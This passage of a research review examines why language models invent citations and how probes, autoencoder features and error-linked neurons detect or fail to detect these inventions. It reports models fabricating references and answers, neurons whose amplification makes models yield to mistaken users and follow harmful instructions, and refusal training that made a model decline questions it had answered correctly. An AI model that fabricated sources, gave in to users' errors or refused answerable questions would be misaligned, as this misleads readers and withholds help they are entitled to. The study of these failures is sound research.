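The function f sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each entry of a is a feature, and the matching row of W_dec is its direction. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty for each nonzero feature. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It had 131,072 features, about 37 times as many as the hidden state has numbers, and only about 30 were active at once. Researchers name a feature after the kind of text that activates it, so the names are interpretations. They can also turn a feature up by adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state, which they call steering.

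Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for features that respond to whether a model can recall facts about a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and had Gemma 2 complete facts about each, such as a film's director. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, then chose the features that best separated the two groups across all four types of name.

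In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Che and Li later tested both features on 800 names not used to select the features, and measured AUCs of 0.874 for the known-name feature and 0.745 for the unknown-name feature (*Does the Model Use the Feature?*, 2026).

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every question, while turning up the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. For instance, it made up an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. Altering the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name direction made it decline far less often.

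These features may affect answers through attention, which later layers use to fetch facts about a name. Turning up the unknown-name feature weakened attention to the name, even when the model knew it. The model made little use of these features when asked directly whether it was sure it knew a given player or film. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering the features changed this only slightly.

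### Steering compared with normal use

Steering shows that a feature can change an answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. When Che and Li repeated this at the lower end of the published range, the share of questions about unknown names that the model declined rose from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature to a high value that it reaches on ordinary questions, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2).

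They also paired 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown names. The model declined the ones about unknown names 27.7 points more often. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from each unknown name to its known partner reproduced 12% of that gap, or about three points, with an interval that included zero. The two features detect unfamiliar names reasonably well but seem to explain little of why the model normally declines. The rest of the hidden state carries more of the relevant information. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points when Che and Li used something's usual name in a question instead of a rare alias. Copying the whole hidden state from one version of the question to the other recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none.

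Two other papers from 2026 differ on whether a model's familiarity signal controls its refusals. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma 4 12B along a single familiarity direction, which raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100% and lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the direction that separated invented places from real ones pushed the model slightly away from refusing. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model gave about 99% probability to repeating the fragment "Nor", and removing the detection signal barely changed this. A model can therefore have a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer as if it knew the name.

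In all these experiments, the question contained the name. When a model lists references, it writes the names itself, and whether it declines is usually settled before it writes the first one. A signal that arises at the seventh entry, for example, comes too late to affect this, although a separate program could still read it.

### A familiar researcher and the wrong paper

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. It appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's website for research on the inner workings of models. The researchers graphed which features activate or suppress one another on a given prompt, then tested these links by changing features.

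When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, it had completed the sentence with "Pickleball". The graph showed that the chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate this group further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball". Turning up the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

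The researchers then asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it could not confidently name one. The known-answer features were inactive for Batson, and turning them up produced an invented answer. For Karpathy, several were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

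Recognising Karpathy's name probably switched off the default refusal, although the model had not recalled a paper of his. It then chose a plausible title from his field. The evidence is one case study, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question also failed to make the model decline, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

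The Karpathy answer links a real person to a real paper, and only the link is false. A score based on how familiar each name is would be high for both.

A larger experiment shows that models can recognize a famous name and still get facts about the person wrong. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish language models on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Linear probes separated famous names from invented ones with AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. But when each model described 42 famous athletes five times each, the smallest model got all five descriptions fully right for none of the athletes, and the largest did so for 19. More lenient grading raised these figures to 6 and 33. The models typically identified the athlete correctly but added a title or medal the athlete had never won. In 2,520 answers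 about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models declined only twice and hedged once.

Separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes was much harder, and no measure did it consistently. The probes also separated famous names from real but obscure ones almost perfectly, so a low score does not mean a person is invented.

### Which parts of a citation are wrong

A reference contains several such links, since its authors, year, venue and DOI must all match its title. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* measured errors in each of these fields. Nine open models wrote references from memory on 50 computer science topics, in lists of 5, 10 and 15 and in eight citation styles, producing about 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in total.

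A program looked up each reference in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. If it found only a partial match or no match, GPT-5.4-mini searched the web, because a paper may exist as both a preprint and a journal article or may be missing from the catalogue. Two experts reviewed 200 labels and agreed with 93% of them. The table shows the percentage of correct fields in lists of 15 for four of the models.

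| Model | Title | Authors | DOI | Year | Venue | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.2 | 13.1 | 53.5 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.4 | 9.1 | 20.2 | 33.8 | 25.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34.1 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 25.5 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 36.5 | 29.2 | 3.0 |

All nine models did worst on authors at every list length, as did the newer models in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues. Citation style made no measurable difference. The bottom row shows a version of Qwen2.5-32B that was further trained into a reasoning model. It did worse than the original on every field except authors, where the two were almost equal.

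Qwen2.5-32B gave a correct DOI more often than a correct title, which the study attributes to the model having memorised many exact identifiers. But the program started its search from the DOI when there was one, so it may have counted a working DOI as correct even when it was attached to the wrong title.

The first two references in a list were the most reliable, and error rates jumped at the third and then stayed roughly level, which fits facts exhaustion. This may also explain why Xu and colleagues found no effect of list length. Their shortest lists had ten entries, so the first two made up at most a fifth of a list, compared with two fifths of a list of five. Mistral's share of correct titles fell from 52.7% in lists of five to 42.5% in lists of ten and 34.1% in lists of 15. The last drop would have been smaller if error rates had stayed level after the second entry, so asking for more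 references may also have made the rest of the list worse.

### Separate probes for each field

The researchers next trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the nine models. They wrote each finished reference as plain text with a marker before and after every field, and had the model read it. For each field, such as the title or year, they trained a separate probe to predict from the hidden states of that field's tokens whether the field was wrong. They put all references on the same topic in either the training data or the test data.

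When tested on the citation field they were trained on, the probes had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92. On the other fields, their AUCs were only 0.46 to 0.59, close to guessing. Of the 64 layers, the author probe worked best at layer 46, the title probe at the last layer, and the year probe at layer 2, where its AUC was 0.830. The year probe got worse in later layers. By layer 2, the network has done little to combine the year with the rest of the reference, so the probe may have learned mainly which years are often wrong, since models make far more errors with recent papers.

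*Where Fake Citations Are Made* concludes that the model encodes errors in each field separately, but the poor transfer between fields does not fully support this. The hidden state of a digit differs from that of a surname in many ways, and a probe trained only on digits would not necessarily learn a pattern that also works on names, even if one exists. Obeso and colleagues trained one probe on names, dates and citations together, and it worked well across the mixture. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* also reports noticeably higher transfer between fields when the experiment was repeated on Mistral Small 24B, so the separation also depends on the model.

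Topic difficulty may have raised the AUCs within fields. Qwen2.5-32B's title accuracy ranged from near 0% on some topics to over 90% on others. The test data covered ten of the 50 topics. If these contributed equally, at most about one in ten pairs of a right and a wrong title came from the same topic, and far fewer from the same list. A probe could therefore have scored well by recognising easy topics from the words in the titles. Using different topics for training and testing prevents a probe from memorising the test topics, but the probe can still learn what easy topics have in common.

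The poor transfer is some evidence against this explanation. If every probe had detected topic difficulty in the same way, the title probe should have worked on the other fields too. But title words reveal the topic much more clearly than a year does, so the concern is greatest for titles. The study does not report an AUC computed within single lists, which would settle the question.

### Neurons that predict false answers

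The study also searched for individual neurons linked to errors in each field, adapting a method by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. The neurons are in the feed-forward part of each layer. Each one produces a number a_n, which the layer multiplies by a fixed vector w_n. The layer's feed-forward output y is the sum of these products. The size of one neuron's contribution relative to the output, which the researchers call CETT, is

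CETT_n = |a_n| × ‖w_n‖ / ‖y‖

Gao and colleagues collected 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to recognise false answers from the neurons' contributions, penalising every nonzero weight so that it kept less than 0.1% of the neurons. On new trivia answers, the classifier identified false ones with 70% to 84% accuracy across six models, compared with 56% to 68% when it used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The selected neurons also worked on questions about invented things in five of the models, but in Llama 3.1 8B they did worse than random neurons.

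Amplifying the selected neurons generally made models more willing to accept false premises, give in to mistaken users and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore think the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, which includes giving an answer when the model doesn't have one. If so, the neurons would be a poor guide to which entry in a list is false, because the pressure to comply is the same for every entry.

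Later tests confirm that such neurons predict errors but cast doubt on whether they play a special role. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, selected 22 neurons in Gemma 3 4B across three sets of questions. Nineteen of them were strongly correlated with neurons that had not been selected, and repeating the selection on resampled data gave substantially different sets of neurons. Switching off the nine neurons selected for trivia lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%.

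In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained such classifiers in six domains. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, a drop similar to the one between citation fields. Several of their tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial news, do not involve recalling facts. Transfer between sets of factual questions is often better. In tests by Cavus and colleagues, a classifier trained on trivia had an AUC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, but one trained on biomedical questions had an AUC of only 0.626 on trivia.

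### Switching off the citation neurons

Qwen2.5-32B has 1,769,472 feed-forward neurons, and many neighbouring ones behave alike. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* therefore used a more cautious selection for each field:

1. A program averaged every neuron's contribution over the tokens of the field, which gave one long list of numbers per reference.
2. A classifier learned to predict from this list whether the field was wrong. Its training minimised BCE + αr Σ|w| + ½α(1 − r) Σw², where w are the classifier's weights and r is 0.8. The first penalty sets most weights to zero, and the second makes the choice among similar neurons less arbitrary.
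3. The researchers repeated the training on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that the classifier chose more than 60% of the time.
4. Of these, they kept only neurons whose larger contribution went with more errors.

This left between 30 neurons for DOIs and 224 for titles. With randomly shuffled labels, no neuron passed the third step.

The researchers then multiplied the output of the selected neurons by a factor β and had the model write new references. A β of 0 switches a neuron off, and a β of 4 quadruples its output. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. For each field, the table shows the percentage that were correct when the researchers changed the neurons selected for that field.

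| Field | Neurons | No change | Switched off | Quadrupled | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Quadrupling the selected neurons' activity lowered accuracy in all five citation fields. Switching them off raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for titles and 6.2 for authors, but hardly changed it for DOIs and lowered it for years and venues. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy in all five fields. The study's clearest evidence that the selected neurons cause errors is the drop in accuracy after quadrupling their activity (p = 0.031). The test of whether switching them off works better than switching off random neurons gave p = 0.062.

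That test treats each field as one observation. The venue result was practically tied and dropped out, and the remaining four comparisons cannot produce a p-value below 1/16, or 0.0625. The result therefore could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the gains. The comparison with random neurons also makes the gains look larger. Title accuracy fell by 16 points after the loss of a tiny fraction of the network, which suggests that any disturbance can easily shift these accuracies. Compared with the unchanged model, only titles and authors clearly improved.

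The sample was also small, with about 100 references per condition (ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt). The gain in titles therefore amounts to six or seven references, and its standard error would be about six percentage points even if the references were independent. The ten topics also seem to have been easy, since 76.3% of titles were correct with no change to the neurons, compared with 45.8% in lists of five across all 50 topics.

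Changing the neurons for one field also affected other fields. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as switching off the author neurons did, but lowered year accuracy. Amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold, which should have caused errors, also raised author accuracy to 23.7% and improved titles, years and venues. With so few references, some of these changes are probably noise, and the gains in titles and authors could be too. The experiment shows that strongly amplifying certain neurons damages references, but it is much weaker evidence that switching them off would make a bibliography more accurate.

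### Several confidences for one citation

Accuracy is well established to differ between the fields of a citation, although the findings about neurons are less certain. For Qwen2.5-32B, a single confidence of 0.4 for the whole citation would be about right for the title but three times too high for the author list. A useful tool might therefore give separate confidences for whether the work exists and whether each detail is correct.

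These confidences depend on one another. If a work doesn't exist, it has no correct authors, so it makes sense to score the details on the assumption that it does:

P(authors right) = P(work exists) × P(authors right, given that the work exists)

In Qwen2.5-32B's lists of 15 references, 40.2% of titles and 13.1% of author lists were correct. If a correct author list always came with a correct title, about a third of the references to real works had the right authors. A reference with a 95% chance of naming a real work would then have about a 31% chance of naming its authors correctly. A reader could rely on the title to find the paper but would need to copy the authors' names from the paper itself.

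Multiplying the confidences of all the fields as if they were independent would give a misleading figure for the whole reference. The product of Qwen2.5-32B's five field accuracies is about 0.4%, but 8.0% of its references were fully correct. The fields tend to be right together, probably because the model has learned some papers thoroughly and others hardly at all. The chance that a reference is entirely correct should therefore be estimated separately, from fully checked references.

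## Whether these signals track memory, plausibility or truth

The results of probing experiments have led many researchers to conclude that a model knows which of its items are real. The argument has four steps:

1. A probe separates real items from invented ones in answers outside its training data.
2. It does so by detecting whether the items are real, rather than some other property that real items tend to have.
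3. This information comes from the model that wrote the answer, rather than from wording that any reader could use.
4. If a probe can read something from a model's hidden states, the model knows it.

The first step is well supported when researchers pool items from many answers, though few have checked it within single answers. The rest is harder to defend. A probe may detect that the model is recalling something it learned, which can be false, or it may pick up differences in wording. Hidden states may also contain information that has no effect on what the model writes, and then it seems odd to say that the model knows it.

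### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on what it has learned about a subject. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". The same association can lead a model to a true statement about his life there or to the false statement that he was born there. (The paper's own example of a true statement is that he studied in Chicago. In fact he taught there.)

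They asked Llama 3 8B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of various people, 12,293 questions in all, and it got 3,506 right. To sort the errors, they ran each question again but blocked attention from the person's name, so that the end of the prompt could not draw on it. They then measured how far the probabilities of the next token had shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ_v P(v) ln(P(v) / M(v)) + ½ Σ_v Q(v) ln(Q(v) / M(v)), where M = (P + Q) / 2

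P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking. The divergence is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they have no token in common. An error counted as "associated" if its shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The table shows how well several signals separated Llama's correct answers from each kind of error, as AUCs.

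| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Agreement across repeated answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral 7B gave similar results, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.63 for the last-token probe. The measure in the bottom row comes from outside the model, yet it nearly matches the probes on unassociated errors. On those errors, the probes could largely be detecting how well known the person is.

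Training the model to decline questions had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that led to them only to 33%.

These results are good evidence that the probes respond largely to recall. Hidden states may still contain some information about truth, since 0.69 is well above guessing. Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors overall and 29% of those about the most popular people. The true share may be higher because the cutoff was strict. Many correct answers must also have fallen below their own average, so some "unassociated" errors probably relied on learned associations too.

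*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) avoids the problem of sorting errors afterwards by planting associations in the training data. The researchers controlled how strongly a person's surname predicted an attribute, then asked the models about people who were not in that data. When the link was stronger, the models gave the attribute that the surname suggested more often, and the detection methods, including linear probes, got worse at recognising these answers as false.

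### A famous author and a paper that does not exist

If probes detect recall, they should catch some invented works by famous authors and miss others. The newspaper reading list credited Min Jin Lee with *Nightshade Market*. Her name is familiar, so a score based on it would suggest that the book is real, as it would have for Karpathy. But the model had to pick the title from many equally plausible ones. Cheang and colleagues found that probabilities were widely spread for unassociated errors and concentrated for both correct answers and associated errors. A probe applied to the title's words might therefore catch this invention.

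GPT-4's invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* should be harder to detect, because its first four words are the title of a real textbook. The model has learned nearly all of the reference, so a recall signal would be high for most of its tokens, whereas a truth signal would be low for the whole entry. Conversely, a real paper that the model barely remembers would get a low recall score.

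Cheang and colleagues did not test references or long answers, so these are predictions. Their method of sorting errors would also need to change. A model that can't attend to the name "Andy Weir" is unlikely to write a science-fiction title, so blocking attention to his name could shift the probabilities a great deal even if the model has learned nothing resembling *The Last Algorithm*. A better test would compare real and invented works by the same famous author, so that a probe couldn't succeed by relying on how familiar the name is.

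### Wording and length

A good probe score may not reflect memory at all, since Naser's classifier could recognise many fabricated references from their wording alone.

Even the length of an answer can help indicate whether it is correct. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared length with published detectors on three sets of short factual questions, and GPT-4o-mini marked the answers. The table shows average AUCs. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states of repeated answers differ.

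| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Wrong answers tended to be longer. Eigenscore correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so length may explain much of its success, although uncertainty could also cause both longer answers and higher scores. Earlier studies had made the problem worse by counting an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. Under that rule, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed, regardless of content. On one question set, perplexity had an AUC of 0.852 for Mistral when answers were marked by word overlap and 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini marked them.

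None of these detectors is trained on labelled examples, so the study is not direct evidence against trained probes. The length of a whole answer is the same for every entry in a list, so it can't identify the fake one, although the length of an entry's title or author list could.

Trained probes have a similar problem on some popular test sets. HaluEval pairs correct answers with false ones written by ChatGPT. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of at least 0.997 for probes on HaluEval's question-answering part. But in *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) reached 0.98 on HaluEval just by comparing the answers' wording with that of reference answers. Their probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

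The wording score needs a reference answer, which an ordinary reader would not have. It shows that the false answers in the data set are worded differently from the true ones, so a probe could succeed without detecting anything about the model's memory. But wording doesn't explain every good result. On HaluBench, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the models answered freely, their results table lists AUCs of about 0.91 for two trained probes and 0.77 for wording.

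Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that ten features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes when models generated answers normally.

### Comparing a model with another reader

Obeso and colleagues found that probes work almost as well on text that another model wrote. The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) use only the hidden states of a separate model that reads the text. Excluding a writing model's answers from the training data lowered their AUC by at most about 0.02. But these probes checked answers against supplied documents, which any model that reads the documents can do.

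If transfer succeeds for recalled facts, the second model may be picking up telltale wording, or it may recognise the real papers from its own training. The signal would be superficial only in the first case. In both cases, the probe's success does not depend on information that only the writing model has.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) came closer to settling the matter in *Masked by Consensus*. For each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B), they trained probes to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own hidden states, and the others used the hidden states of the other models reading the same question.

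On the full test sets, a probe on a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over a probe on another model's. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs that the other would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the probe on the model's own states did better for all three models on all three sets of factual questions, but not in mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with the models retrieving facts from memory.

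The advantage was small. It averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUC for the original three models in a version that also included the hidden states of the larger Qwen3 32B. The reported percentages imply that probes on the models' own states had AUCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The test is deliberately hard, because it removes most of the difficulty that the models share. The result shows that hidden states contain some information about the model's own memory, but probably not enough to account for AUCs of 0.9.

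Ashuach and colleagues also applied their probes to the question, before the model had written anything, so their results reveal little about separate items. For a list of references, a decisive test would compare three predictors: a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the list, a probe on a second model reading it, and a classifier given only the text. The list would contain both invented entries and real papers that the first model can recall and the second can't. If only the first probe ranked the real papers higher, the signal would have to come from the writing model's memory. If the text classifier did just as well, the hidden states would add nothing.

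### Answers that do not reach the output

A model may not use the right information even if its hidden states contain it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for correct answers inside models that had just given wrong ones. They put 500 PopQA questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model's first answer token was wrong, they checked whether its middle layers favoured the first token of the correct answer over the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other authors for a question about a book.

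They used three methods to decode the hidden states. The simplest, called the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. The second translates the earlier layer into the form the output step expects before applying that step. The third is a trained probe.

| Method | Errors where the correct answer was decodable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Translated hidden states | 33–43% |
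| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| All three methods | 10–16% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |

A random ranking would put the correct token above eight others one time in nine, or 11%, close to the result with random labels. The trained probe found the correct token clearly more often than chance, but only for a minority of the errors, and the methods often disagreed about which errors.

Whether the model gives the answer depends on the final hidden state h. Each token v has a score z_v = h · w_v, where w_v is that token's vector in the output step. The correct token a wins only if its margin over every other token is positive:

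margin = z_a − max_(v ≠ a) z_v

Ruscio and Thompson raised the part of h that points towards the correct token to its typical level in the model's successful answers. This made the correct token the model's top choice in 83–92% of the errors, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. But the complete answer was correct in only 31–38% of cases, because a correct first token often led to the wrong name. The change also requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't repair real output.

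When Ruscio and Thompson compared errors with similar margins, this method fixed those with a decodable answer less often than those without one in all eight models. Finding an answer in the middle layers therefore doesn't mean that the model was close to giving it, and Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating decodability as belief.

There is stronger evidence that the models could have produced some of the correct answers they missed. Changing a question's format sometimes changed the answer. Copying the hidden state from a version that succeeded into one that failed, about three quarters of the way through the network, produced the correct first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying from a different question did so in 0–12%. Each model had only 18 to 45 pairs of successful and failed versions.

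An invented reference differs from a wrong quiz answer because there is no particular real paper that the model should have named instead. The output could instead be leaving out a judgment that the title is invented. Villuri and colleagues studied hidden judgments like this, but about logic rather than memory. They gave Qwen3 0.6B a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. It answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, half of which had a false conclusion, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

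Most of this information was still present in the model's output scores. The difference between the scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUC of 0.887, but "YES" always scored higher. Moving the cutoff for that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the hidden states. On another task, tracking an ant's moves across a grid, the AUCs for long routes were only 0.54 for the output scores and 0.58 for the probe, so there was little hidden information to recover.

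The logic experiment also shows why decodability alone is weak evidence of privileged knowledge. A probe on a different model, Phi-3.5, had an AUC of 0.990 on the same questions, which was higher than the AUC of the probe on the model that answered them.

### Training a model on known facts

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on a database of facts, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. The largest model had 1.6 billion parameters. The researchers kept some subjects out of training, then gave the models a subject and a relation and had them complete the fact.

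Even the largest model, trained for many passes on 1% of the database, was wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had seen. Lowering the temperature to zero cut this to about 1.5%, but when a question had several correct answers, such as who wrote a paper, the model then gave fewer of them. On subjects outside the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time.

Hron and colleagues then trained detectors to recognise the false completions. One type added a new output layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. The other retrained a full copy of the model and worked better. A retrained copy may learn to recognise errors in ways the original model does not, so its success is weaker evidence of what the original's hidden states contained.

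They report that errors became harder to detect as models got larger. Their measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged answers that are false. This measure depends on how often the model is wrong, although they state that it does not. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If half the answers are false, 89% of its flags are correct. If only 5% are false, 30% are correct, although the detector is no worse at telling true from false. Larger models made fewer errors, so this effect alone could have lowered their detectors' scores. The trend may still be real, because in the tests by Tan and colleagues, a larger share of the larger models' errors were stable errors, which are harder to detect.

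A training set with known contents, including some false statements, could show whether a signal tracks memory, plausibility or truth. The table shows the score each kind of signal should give.

| Item | Memory | Plausibility | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, in the training data | High | High | High |
| False, in the training data | High | High | Low |
| True, not in the training data | Low | High if it looks typical | High |
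| Invented, looks typical | Low | High | Low |

The third row is of limited use for arbitrary facts such as song titles. A model cannot tell whether a fact it never saw is true, so no signal could reliably match the last column. The second row is a better test of whether a signal tracks memory or truth, and the fourth tests whether it tracks memory or plausibility. The database in Hron and colleagues' experiment contained no deliberately false statements, so the study could not distinguish memory from truth.

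### What it can mean for a model to know

Someone who believes that models know which references are real could accept that the signal tracks memory but argue that this is enough for references. Most real papers appear in several places in the training data, and models rarely guess a real title. A signal that separates remembered titles from the rest would therefore identify most of the fakes. People also rely on memory to know that a book exists, and their false memories can feel as certain as true ones.

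Ashuach and colleagues' results support this reply, because they found information about factual recall that other models' hidden states did not supply. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds evidence from 412 answers that had not yet stated a result after 48 tokens. A probe predicted the result's correctness with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens. Only 45 of the answers were wrong, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Across questions, the visible text predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states. But the hidden states still helped to distinguish between two answers to the same question, and the question's difficulty cannot explain that.

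Whether this counts as knowledge depends on the definition. Villuri and colleagues say that a model knows something to the extent that a linear classifier can predict it from the hidden states, and expresses it to the extent that the answer reveals it. This definition makes the fourth step of the argument true by definition. It is also easy to meet, because the model need not use the information and another reader might have it too.

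Ashuach and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the model's own states must reveal something that outside readers cannot work out. There is evidence that models have a small amount of such knowledge about single factual answers, but no one has yet made the comparison for the entries of a list. A still stricter definition would require the information to affect what the model writes or says when asked. The features for known and unknown names do poorly by that definition, since setting them to values they normally reach hardly changed how often the model declined to answer.

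A program that marks doubtful references can read the model's hidden states directly, so the model needs to have only the weakest kind of knowledge, which is information in those states about whether a reference is real. To claim that a model knowingly gave a false reference, one would have to show that the model could have used that information and wrote the reference anyway.

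## Leaving out or marking doubtful items

A program with a score for every item still needs a rule for the doubtful ones. Suppose a true item is worth b to the reader and a false one costs c. An item with probability p of being true is then worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, and leaving it out is worth nothing. Keeping it is therefore better when

p > c / (b + c)

If an invented reference does four times as much harm as a real one does good, a reference is worth including only when it has at least a 0.8 probability of being real. CURE uses the same cutoff for its final answers. A lawyer who puts the harm at 50 times the benefit needs a threshold of 0.98, while a student who only wants leads may accept 0.5.

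Suppose ten references have calibrated scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The scores add up to 6, so on average six of them are real references. In the table, b is 1 and c is 4.

| Keep references scoring above | Kept | Real | Invented | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 | −10.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.85 | 0.15 | 2.25 |

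The 0.8 threshold removes 3.6 of the four expected made-up references and 1.4 of the six expected real ones. Each row is one point on the false discovery curve, and the best point depends on how bad it is to keep a made-up reference compared with deleting a real one. The threshold helps only if scores differ between items. If the model had given all ten references a score of 0.6, which would also be calibrated, the rule would delete the whole list.

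Even in the best row, the chance that all five remaining references are real is 0.95³ × 0.90 × 0.85, or 66%, if errors are independent. Someone who needs a list with no fakes needs a different threshold.

### A guarantee for the whole answer

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted conformal prediction to this problem. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. It works in five steps:

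1. People label every claim in n answers as true or false.
2. A program scores each claim, for instance by counting how many of five extra answers contain it.
3. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. This lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
4. The program sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
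5. In new answers, it keeps only the claims that reach the chosen threshold.

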